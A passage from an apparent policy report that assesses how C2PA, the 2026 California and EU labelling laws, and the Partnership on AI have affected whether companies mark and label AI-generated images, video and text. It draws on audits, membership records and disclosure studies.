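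A manifest can be recovered only if someone has stored it and the viewer's software can find it. C2PA does not prescribe a central repository, and its members were still discussing in 2025 how software should find the right repository. Detection is another weak point. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors.

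Losses compound from stage to stage. The rates below are invented, but they show how a system can fail most of the time even if no stage is very weak.

| Stage | Illustrative rate | Files left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the file | 90% | 900 |
| The mark survives the upload | 80% | 720 |
| The platform reads the mark | 70% | 504 |
| The platform shows a label | 80% | 403 |

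Each rate applies only to the files that got through the previous stage, so the overall result is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40

About 40% of the files end up labelled. That share would rise to only about 45% if every generator marked every file, and to about 58% if the platforms read every surviving mark. If any one stage fails completely, no files are labelled.

### How C2PA grew

C2PA combined two earlier efforts, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led. It published a draft specification in September 2021 and the first full version in January 2022, about a year after its founding.

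The companies with the largest AI products and social platforms mostly joined later. According to C2PA, Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Meta and Amazon in September. TikTok, previously a general member, joined the committee in July 2026. Companies can join the committee only by invitation, according to an introductory presentation by C2PA (2025). Arm and Intel, both founders, are no longer on the committee, and Twitter joined in 2021 but left after Elon Musk bought it. Overall membership rose from more than 200 organisations in January 2025 to more than 500 in July 2026.

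C2PA's conformance programme began in June 2025. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* calls this a soft launch and compares the programme to the testing of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. The soft launch may be why C2PA (2026) dates the programme to late 2025.

A company that wants to take part signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the specification and protects its signing keys. If the product passes, the company can get a certificate from an authority on the official trust list. The certificate records the product's security level. The programme also covers certification authorities and software that reads credentials. By May 2026, 31 companies had products that had passed, and more than 120 others had expressed interest.

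The programme gives C2PA a little leverage. C2PA said it would freeze the interim trust list, which preceded the official one, on 1 January 2026. Software that relies on the official list will not report credentials from a new, untested product as "trusted". This sanction matters only if customers or platforms care whether credentials are reported as trusted, and it has no effect on platforms that never read them.

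### What companies say they have adopted

Camera makers have adopted Content Credentials alongside AI companies, because the format can also show that a photograph came from a camera. Leica's M11-P was the first camera to support it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI Symposium 2023*. Sony added it to a professional video camera in 2025. In September 2025, Google announced support in its Pixel 10 phones (Fortune, 2025), extending the format beyond professional photographers.

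OpenAI says it adds credentials to every video from its Sora app. In August 2026, Adobe began attaching them automatically to AI-generated and AI-edited content across its main product lines, including content made in Adobe's software with other companies' models. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains the change by citing new regulations, so it was not due to C2PA alone.

Platforms have announced the largest labelling figures. TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total includes labels based on invisible watermarks and labels added by creators, so it doesn't show how many came from Content Credentials, C2PA's format. It also doesn't show how many AI-generated items TikTok failed to label, which only a test that starts with known AI content can measure.

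### Marking at the source in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 19 of 50 image generators and recorded which kind of mark each one used. They generated at least two images with each system on its standard settings, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then searched the documentation, any available code and the image files for signs of marking.

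Only five of the 50 systems used C2PA's format: ChatGPT, Adobe Firefly, Runway, Microsoft's Bing Image Creator and Mistral's Le Chat. Seven others used different kinds of metadata. Eight used an invisible watermark, including Google's Gemini, which also used metadata. Of the 19 systems that used metadata or a watermark, five marked only some of the images the researchers generated.

These results only partly match C2PA membership. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI had seats on the steering committee, but so did Google, whose Gemini did not use the format. Mistral did use it, although it is not on C2PA's current membership list. Non-members can implement the specification without paying a licence fee.

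The company's size and business model mattered more. Eight of the ten systems whose providers had built their own models marked their images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 ran on models from companies that marked images in their own apps, but products that other firms built on those models did not automatically add the marks. A company can therefore report truthfully that its app marks every image while the model behind that app produces unmarked images in other firms' products.

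Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies had their own reasons to mark images, such as keeping AI-generated pictures out of their training data or off their platforms. If so, C2PA gave some companies a convenient format for something they already wanted to do.

Companies were less willing to label images visibly. Nine of the 50 systems could produce an image with a visible label, but five of those let users remove it or applied it only in the free version. The researchers attribute the rarity of visible labels to the effect on users' experience, since adding a label is neither expensive nor technically difficult.

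The study may have missed some marks. The researchers could not rule out undisclosed watermarks, and some systems had no download button, so the researchers may have removed metadata when saving the images. But the figure of 19 includes the five systems that marked their images inconsistently.

### One video on eight platforms

In October 2025, Washington Post journalists tested what happens to a correctly marked AI video after upload (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). They generated a video with Sora, confirmed that its credential named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI, and posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings.

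All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in the video's description, which viewers had to open.

One video cannot show how often a platform labels AI content, but all eight platforms removed the credential, which suggests that this was normal practice. TikTok and LinkedIn had said that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with C2PA. Some companies therefore broke a promise by not labelling the video, while others had made no promise that covered it, which is a gap in the voluntary system.

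OpenAI's own marking was also incomplete. The version of Sora for software developers attached neither a credential nor a visible watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues had found the same gap between a company's app and its developer service among image generators.

Google spokesperson Christa Muldoon told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one part of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, then C2PA's executive chair, said that people must have access to information about how content was made and that the industry needed to keep developing its approach. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

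### Two audits of the major platforms

Indicator published the results of a much larger test on 23 October 2025. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from anyone else's.

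Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Poor coordination between companies cannot explain those failures, because a company that owns both the generator and the platform can mark and label its own content without C2PA.

None of the companies that replied disputed the results. Representatives of Meta, Pinterest and TikTok, who spoke only on background, described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not answer requests for comment. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and has been a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He said many platforms read the data, but some use it only internally. He expected them to display more of it in the coming months.

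The second audit, published on 18 March 2026, partly confirmed his prediction. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was attaching C2PA metadata more consistently.

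The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two samples differed, and a platform's score depends partly on which generators supplied the files. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of files from three companies, two of which mark everything and one of which marks nothing that outsiders can read. A platform that reads every available mark would score only 67%. Pinterest's rise from 55% to 67% could therefore reflect a different mixture of files as well as a change in its practice.

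TikTok's improvement is more convincing. In October it labelled none of the content from outside tools. The second audit used only such content, which should have lowered TikTok's score, but TikTok labelled about a third of it.

The results also varied with the device Indicator used for the upload. Indicator compared the experience to a slot machine, though it found patterns in the failures. The lack of a label on these platforms is therefore very weak evidence that a picture is real.

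LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. Those platforms were evidently able to recognise another company's content.

### Meta's own AI content

Indicator also reported that Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service, although the company had been on C2PA's steering committee for 18 months.

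The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024) said that Meta had used Content Credentials to help label AI images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, which means reading marks that other companies attach. The announcement did not promise that Meta would attach the same marks to its own output, and C2PA's membership agreement doesn't require members to do so.

The arrangement resembles the free riding in the two-firm model. Meta can use the credentials that OpenAI and Adobe attach, while platforms that receive Meta's images get no credentials. Nobody outside Meta has shown that free riding was its motive, but C2PA's rules didn't discourage it.

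Meta's images may still have carried marks despite this finding. Meta had earlier reported using metadata and an invisible watermark, and IPTC notes that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images. Other platforms may have missed Meta's images because they checked for a different metadata format. But a difference in format cannot explain Instagram's own poor score, since Meta controls what Instagram checks for.

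The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, also criticised the company. In March 2026 the board told Meta to do more about deceptive AI-generated content and to expand its labelling, including its use of C2PA, as Weatherbed reported in *Meta’s deepfake moderation isn’t good enough, says Oversight Board*.

Meta has since taken other approaches. Instagram introduced an optional tag for people who post AI content, but EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* points out that the tag works only if creators choose to use it. Meta also launched Content Seal, an invisible watermark for images from its Muse models, according to AInauten's *Meta made its own AI detection system*.

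### What C2PA changed

The best evidence that C2PA influenced a major company is that Google adopted its format, which competitors also use, despite having a working watermark of its own. Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, but Gemini was still using Google's own watermark and other metadata when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested it. Google then built Content Credentials into its Pixel 10 phones, and by March 2026 it was attaching them more consistently to AI content.

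The change also coincided with preparations for labelling laws in California and the EU. Even the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the format, acknowledges that regulation "undeniably accelerated" adoption in 2025. But the EU's rules don't require C2PA; they accept several techniques, including watermarks, metadata and fingerprints, as long as the marking is effective and interoperable where technically feasible. So although the law can explain why a company marked its content, C2PA helps explain why several companies did so in the same way.

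A common format is useful even if the companies would have marked their content anyway, because platforms do not need a separate detector for each company. C2PA also produced a public specification, free checking tools and a list of products that have passed its tests. A single company could not easily have persuaded its competitors to accept any of these.

C2PA had much less influence over what viewers saw. A platform can benefit from reading credentials without showing a label, for example by using them to filter training data or detect spam. Showing the label mainly benefits the viewer, and it may make a post less attractive. The incentives were similar for Do Not Track, a signal that browsers sent but most websites had little reason to act on.

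Outside experts disagree about how much of the problem is technical. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI told Indicator that companies with genuine technical difficulties should identify them so that others could help. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA at once and "simply need the will to prioritize it". The perfect scores for OpenAI's content on three platforms support Quinn's view, at least for files that arrive with a mark the platform can read. Platforms would need other means to detect content from tools that attach no mark.

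## What changed once labelling became law in 2026?

On 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act and Article 50 of the EU AI Act both began requiring companies to mark AI-generated content. Comparing practice before and after that date gives a rough test of what a legal duty adds to a voluntary specification. California's law was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the state postponed it in October 2025. HaystackID, a legal-technology company, cites two attorneys who wrote that the delay was designed to match the European timetable.

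### What the laws require

*New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, sets out California's duties as they stood on 2 August, and the European Commission describes the European ones. In both, "provider" means the company that produces the AI system.

| | California on 2 August | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Providers covered** | Those with over one million monthly users and a system open to Californians | Those with a generative AI system on the EU market |
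| **Media** | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text |
| **Hidden mark** | Names the provider, system and version, with the date and a unique identifier | Shows that AI generated or altered the content |
| **Visible label** | Providers must offer it as an option | Professional users must disclose deepfakes and some texts |
| **Detection** | Each provider must offer a free public detector | Content must be detectable |
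| **Maximum penalty** | $5,000 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Professional users must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

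Europe's marking duty took effect in two steps. Systems launched from 2 August had to mark their output immediately, while providers of older systems had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer were already on the market, according to Ball (2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). For the first four months, California's law required marking for those products, but Europe's did not.

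The penalties in Europe and California give large companies very different incentives to comply. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a European fine of up to €300 million. In California, a missing detector costs a company $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, if it counts as one violation. The total could be much higher if a court treated every unmarked image as a separate violation. Only public officials, such as the state attorney general, can sue under California's law. Anyone can see that a company has no public detector, so the main uncertainty in such a case is whether officials will act.

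Enforcement in Europe is still being set up. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct or withdraw a system, and fine them. The report adds that common European marking standards and detailed rules on making detectors work together were still being prepared in December.

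California rewrote its law less than two months after it took effect. The amending act, SB 1000, became law on 30 September and applied immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it made these main changes:

- It removed the one-million-user threshold, so small providers now have the same duties as large ones.
- It dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label.
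- It replaced the detector with a "disclosure verification tool", which another organisation may supply.
- It required hidden marks to follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards.

The visible label divided the bill's supporters. TechNet, a technology industry association, called the requirement unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to removing it because visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes both positions. The bill's author argued that visible labels can mislead people into treating everything without a label as authentic. That is a fair concern while so much AI content is unlabelled, but under the amendment, a provider can now meet its California duties without telling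 an ordinary viewer anything.

SB 1000 also covers products built on another company's model. In the 2025 study of 50 image generators, such products often lacked marks. If a provider knows that a licensee has modified the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. Once notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee reports doing neither, or doesn't report, the provider must tell the attorney general. But providers have no duty to monitor their licensees, so a provider that doesn't check may never learn of a violation to report.

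### The European code of practice

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a particular way to mark content, so the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice, which it published in June 2026. Independent experts led two working groups, one on marking by providers and the other on disclosure by professional users. The participants included AI companies, developers of detection tools, academics and civil-society organisations. The code is non-binding and came from a multistakeholder process, much like the output of the forums in this comparison, but it is backed by a binding law.

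A company can choose which of the code's two sections to sign, but it can't pick individual commitments within a section. Signatories may rely on the code to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must prove that their own methods are adequate, and they may have to compare those methods with the code and answer more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Refusing to sign is not itself a breach. Signing lowers legal costs and risk, which gives companies a self-interested reason to follow a voluntary code.

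About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The list that the European Commission (2026) published on 18 November has 266, of which 103 signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic and Mistral, but only four of C2PA's eleven steering members: Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe did not sign that section, but it says business customers cannot turn off the Content Credentials that its software attaches to AI content. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence that a company doesn't mark its content.

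WITNESS, a human-rights group that took part in the drafting, welcomed the code's use of several kinds of mark and free detectors. It mainly criticised the code for requiring only a signal that AI made the content. WITNESS (2026) wanted the code to also require a record of the content's origin and later changes, such as Content Credentials, but the code only encourages one. The code also encourages, but does not require, marking by developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it has no strong requirements for public reporting. California's law requires more detail, so a company using one system in both markets may have to exceed the European minimum for images, video and audio.

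### The August census of detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from thirteen companies whose services appeared to have more than a million monthly users:

- Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and TikTok
- xAI, which makes Grok
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make video avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio

Indicator reported that seven of the thirteen did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The investigators ran 243 tests and found only one detector that recognised every image from its own company's AI tool.

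Companies above California's threshold that had no detector appear to have breached the law as it then stood, though a court would have to decide. The case under European law is weaker. The Act requires content to be detectable, but the commitment to build a public detector comes from the code, and only 82 organisations had signed the relevant section when the census appeared. Older systems also had until December to comply. The census is better evidence that companies were unprepared for California's start date, though they had known about the law since 2024.

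Existing detectors had serious limits too. Meta released a public one during the summer. In July, Reuters cropped 40 Meta AI images to between a third and a half of their original size and tested the detector on them. It missed 22 (55%), Indicator reported. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. OpenAI's detector accepts images and audio but not video, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's verification service. It also finds no watermark in content that OpenAI's models made before the company adopted watermarking.

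A repeat of the census might find fewer apparent breaches even if companies had done very little. SB 1000 lets a provider send users to another organisation's tool, provided that the tool can read the provider's marks and meets the law's other conditions. If one of the free C2PA-compatible tools qualifies, a company that already attaches Content Credentials could comply without building its own detector, and a count of company detectors would understate compliance. A better measure is the share of each company's marked files that a member of the public can verify with the tool the company recommends.

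### What companies did before and after August

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a change caused by the law. On 14 August 2026, it announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act.

A language model often has several equally suitable choices for the next word and picks one at random. Anthropic's method instead uses a secret key and the preceding few words to pick. The text looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude wrote it. Short passages contain too few choices for this to work well. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, after discussions with major providers.

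The timing strengthens the case that the law caused the change. Models launched in the EU from 2 August carry marks from their first day, while Anthropic is adding them to older models over the following months. This follows the law's distinction between new and existing systems, which a company responding only to customers or to an industry norm would have had little reason to adopt. Anthropic also applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, so the European rule changes the product for users elsewhere.

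The watermark has a drawback for some of those users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office could mark its own writing as AI-generated by using Claude to tidy or translate it. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation will carry it because Claude chooses every word. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited someone else's.

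Other companies acted before the law applied. *AI Content Detection via Watermarking Hits 95%* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI added Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, to its existing Content Credentials in May 2026. TikTok, like Meta, released a detector during the summer. These companies may have been preparing for August, since building a detector takes time and both laws had been enacted in 2024. They also had other reasons to act. Meta, for example, named AI transparency as one of its priorities for the US midterm elections. The law's effect therefore includes some changes made before 2 August, but not every change that year.

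Comparing companies that the laws cover with companies that they don't would help, but few companies remain outside the laws. California's user threshold allowed this comparison for 59 days, until SB 1000 removed the difference. Providers with slightly more than a million monthly users had to mark their images, while those with slightly fewer did not, and the two groups were probably similar otherwise. Comparing countries is also difficult if companies follow Anthropic and apply the same marks everywhere.

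The most practical test of the law's effect now is to repeat the 2025 study of image generators, which found machine-readable marks in 19 of 50 systems. The repeat should use the same 50 systems and similar prompts, and start after 2 December, when the European exemption for older systems ended. A large rise in marking among the small companies that had previously marked nothing would be strong evidence that the law caused the change, because many of them had no obvious commercial reason to start. Further improvement at Google or OpenAI would be weaker evidence, since both were already marking content.

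### Did the law succeed where C2PA had not?

One reading is that the law got companies to label AI content when the coalition could not. C2PA could not compel anyone to use its specification, and only five of the 50 generators in the 2025 study did. The laws require labelling from every provider they cover. Anthropic's explanation of its watermark supports this reading, as does Indicator's report that some companies committed to watermarking only after the laws took effect.

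The other reading is that the law was workable because usable specifications already existed. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials, which any compatible checker can read, to images and other supported files. For text, it adapted a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It did not have to invent either technique in the two months between the code's publication and the start of the labelling duty. If the regulator had needed to commission the technology first, it would probably have had to set a much later deadline or accept a different format from each company.

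California's labelling law depended on existing specifications to work. Its 2024 act specified what information providers had to include but did not require a format compatible with widely adopted standards. A 2025 amendment required large platforms to read provenance data, but only data that complied with such standards. A provider could therefore have obeyed the law with marks that no platform had to read. SB 1000 closed this gap by defining provenance data as information in a format compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. The definition doesn't require C2PA's format, but it gives providers a strong reason to use a format that platforms already support.

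This evidence better supports the claim that C2PA made marks compatible than the claim that it led companies to mark content at all. Governments can require a mark without an industry forum, and they can write their own specification, as China did. The text watermark came from one company's research, not from C2PA. C2PA contributed a shared format for media files that lawmakers could build on, so the law did not have to settle the technical details of signatures, certificates and editing histories.

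The three chairs of the European working group on marking said that California's act had been instrumental in helping them define and negotiate their rules, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker's office. Becker wrote the act and had every reason to publicise the statement. Still, it suggests that Europe's voluntary code drew on another government's binding law as well as on industry practice.

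### Platforms, and the comparison with China

None of the duties that began in August directly required social platforms to label AI content that users upload, which is where earlier tests found the most failures. Better marking alone can only partly fix this, because a marked file still goes unlabelled if the platform drops or ignores the mark.

California will extend its law to large platforms on 1 January 2027, requiring them to detect standard-compliant provenance data and show users what it contains, and forbidding them to knowingly remove it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). The law will apply to companies that host AI systems for others from the same day, and to makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Utah already has similar rules for platforms, covering content created after 6 May 2026, but it protects companies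 that adopt reasonable safeguards.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, gave platforms a labelling duty from the start. Generators must add a record to the file's metadata and, where the content could confuse the public, a visible label. Platforms must check uploads for this record and, if they find it, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the record is missing but there are other signs of AI generation, the platform must label the post as suspected AI content. A mandatory national standard defines the format. On paper, these rules cover every stage from the generator to the viewer, including those that C2PA left to each platform's discretion. Measuring compliance would take an audit like the one Indicator ran on Instagram, YouTube and other platforms.

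Platforms have a commercial reason to resist prominent labels. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, cites evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know media is AI-generated. California's January deadline should therefore provide a cleaner test than August did. The format is already in place, several platforms can recognise another company's marks, and Indicator's March 2026 audit provides a baseline. If labelling rates for similar files rise sharply in early 2027, the new duty will be a more plausible explanation than a sudden improvement in the technology.

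## Have partnerships of companies and civil society changed what their members do?

The Partnership on AI says it has changed a few procedures at member companies, but outsiders have checked very little of this. Its guidance on "responsible" development is harder to test than C2PA's specification, because nobody can tell whether a company followed it by inspecting a file. Two narrower efforts, a 2024 accord on deceptive AI in elections and a shared safety benchmark called AILuminate, have had similar trouble.

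### The Partnership's early years and Access Now's resignation

Five technology companies founded the Partnership on AI. It held its first meeting of all partners in Berlin in 2017 and started its working groups in 2018. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human-rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020).

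Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, left that month after about a year as a member. On joining, it had said that ethical principles were only a first step and that binding safeguards must follow. In its resignation letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or persuade them to consult civil society systematically. It also found the Partnership's publications of little use because members' views differed so much.

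Facial recognition was the main example. Access Now wanted a ban on biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans on facial recognition. Amazon and Microsoft, both founders of the Partnership, sold it. The Partnership published an educational resource on the technology but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft nevertheless temporarily stopped selling it to police in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States.

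Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that its programmes had been running for only two years. She told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a challenge to build deepfake detectors. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally, but she declined to name the companies.

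Neither side offered evidence that an outsider could check. Access Now reported one member's experience, and it was asking companies to give up a product, which is a demanding test of influence. Lyons's best example of a change inside companies involved companies she would not name. The dispute does show that having many non-profit members doesn't guarantee non-profits much influence over what companies sell.

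Some other rights groups are no longer members. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members of the Partnership on AI in 2020 but are not on the partner list in its 2025 annual report, though the ACLU is. These three may have left over similar disagreements, or because they had better uses for their staff's time.

According to the Partnership on AI's published timeline, Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on "data enrichment" in 2022. This is the Partnership's clearest claim to have changed a company's practice. The recommendations concern the treatment of workers who label and check the data used to train AI. Treating these workers better does little to make a model more attractive to customers, so the guidance is a plausible reason for the change. But the timeline lists no other company that adopted the recommendations.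 Also according to the timeline, Meta cited the Partnership's publication norms when it released a language model, OPT-175B, in 2022. The citation shows that Meta knew about the norms, but not that it would have released the model differently without them.

### The synthetic-media framework

The Partnership launched its framework for synthetic media in 2023 with ten founding supporters. The framework recommends practices for organisations that build generative tools, create media with them or distribute the results. It mainly covers telling audiences about the use of AI, obtaining consent, and separating responsible uses from harmful ones.

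Supporters had to write a case study on how they applied the framework, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024). This is stricter than many voluntary pledges, which don't require companies to report anything after signing. The first set of studies covered transparency, consent and harmful uses. The second covered "direct disclosure", the Partnership's term for labels and other signals that an audience can see.

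The 16 case studies from 2024 are a weaker record of industry adoption than they first appear, because only ten came from companies: Adobe, Bumble, D-ID, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and Truepic. The others came from the broadcasters BBC and CBC, the non-profits Thorn and WITNESS, a group of academic researchers and the Partnership itself. Google and two civil-society organisations submitted studies in a final round in 2025.

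The annual report presents the studies as showing how partners are "implementing" the framework, but its summary doesn't identify a product that any of them changed as a result. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI is quoted as saying that the framework had been "beneficial towards collectively working out ways" to address the challenges of AI. This praises the discussion, but a company could say the same without having changed anything.

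Some supporters were also working on ways to record where media came from before the framework existed. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in 2021, two years earlier, so that work didn't begin in response to the framework. The framework could still have influenced later decisions, such as how to word a label or when to ask for consent. To show that, a case study would need to describe what the company did before, what it changed and when.

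The annual report describes no outside verification of the case studies. Indicator's October 2025 audit of platform labelling is a partial check, because the owners of Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube had each submitted a case study. Pinterest had not submitted one, but it labelled the largest share of AI content. With only one company for comparison, the audit cannot show that the framework had no effect, but it gives no sign that the framework's supporters were better at labelling.

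### Documentation and foundation models

The Partnership's ABOUT ML initiative promotes standard documentation for machine-learning systems, including how developers built them. Three organisations piloted it: the accounting-software company Intuit, the UN's humanitarian affairs office and Biologit. None develops leading general-purpose models, so the pilots could show whether the documentation was practical but not whether the largest AI developers would adopt it.

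The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides an outside measure of what those developers disclose. It scores them out of 100 on the information they publish about how they build, test and release their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest scores for 13 developers. Five of them are on the Partnership's 2025 partner list:

| Developer | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
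| IBM | 95 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| **Average of the five partners** | **48** |
| **Average of the eight other developers** | **36** |

The 12-point gap comes from IBM, since the other four partners average 36.5, almost the same as the non-members. Among the non-members, Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, well above Google and OpenAI. Stanford HAI reports that developers of open models and those selling mainly to businesses tend to score higher, which suggests that a company's customers affect its transparency more than membership does. The average for all developers rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40, so there has been no steady improvement that the guidance could explain.

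In October 2023, the Partnership on AI released guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In 2025 it published a progress report on how developers document their models' effects after release. The Partnership says the US standards agency NIST has cited the report. Two years after the guidance, the transparency index still shows major gaps in what companies disclose about these effects.

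### What companies disclose in formal reports

In November 2025 the Partnership published a much broader review of corporate disclosure, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell. They examined more than 200 reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 companies in other industries. These included financial filings, sustainability reports and official AI policies, but not ordinary web pages or publicity. The researchers mainly recorded whether a company covered a topic, and counted borderline cases as coverage.

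| Topic | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory risk | 88% | 80% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 88% | 40% |
| Fairness and bias | 80% | 48% |
| Environmental harm from AI | 48% | 12% |
| Effects on the workforce | 44% | 20% |
| Concerns raised by stakeholders | 12% | 8% |

The last row is the most relevant to a partnership meant partly to make companies listen to other people. Twenty-two of the 25 technology companies described a commitment to responsible AI, but only three described the views or concerns of stakeholders. The reviewers also found that the reports lacked quantitative measures and did not disclose the risks of specific AI models. A reader may therefore be unable to tell how well a company follows its principles.

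Of the topics in the review's summary, companies most often covered legal and regulatory risk (84% of all 50 companies) and cybersecurity risk (80%). Both appeared mainly in financial reports, and securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about significant risks. Legal duties may therefore explain more of this disclosure than voluntary guidance does.

The review withholds company names, so it can't show whether the Partnership's members disclose more than other companies. Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted to inform the field without shaming anyone, and they described the review as a one-off exercise. Withholding names probably made the review easier to discuss with companies, but it prevented the comparison that would best test the Partnership's influence.

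The Partnership has since announced a public hub where organisations can report their actions, progress and outcomes, along with an annual assessment of whether those actions produce real-world results. A working group that includes people from outside the partner network will guide the assessment. The assessment could provide much better evidence than the case studies did if it names companies and checks their claims against their products, but it will have the same weakness if it relies on what companies choose to submit.

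### Does the Partnership work indirectly?

Counting changes at member companies may miss much of what a body like this does. It might introduce terms that later appear in company policies, teach the staff who write those policies, or supply ideas to governments. The Partnership has some evidence for each, but none of it is conclusive.

The evidence on policy is the easiest to document. The White House's AI Bill of Rights cited the ABOUT ML work in 2022, and in 2024 several US agencies, including NIST and the Department of Labor, cited the Partnership's publications. The Partnership also contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But a citation doesn't show that an agency would have written something different without the source, and the EU code had many other contributors.

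Researchers could test whether the Partnership influenced a law or code by comparing successive drafts with the Partnership's submissions. The strongest evidence would be a requirement that nobody else had proposed and that first appeared, in similar words, after the Partnership proposed it. Researchers would then need to check whether companies changed their products to meet it.

Influence through staff is harder to see. Microsoft has listed the Partnership among the groups it participates in and learns from, and Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's responsible AI work, joined the Partnership's board in 2024. She could carry ideas between the two organisations. To show that this happens, researchers could compare teams that took part in a working group with similar teams that didn't, using internal documents from before and after. Interviews alone would be weaker evidence, because people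 who have spent years on a project have reason to believe it mattered.

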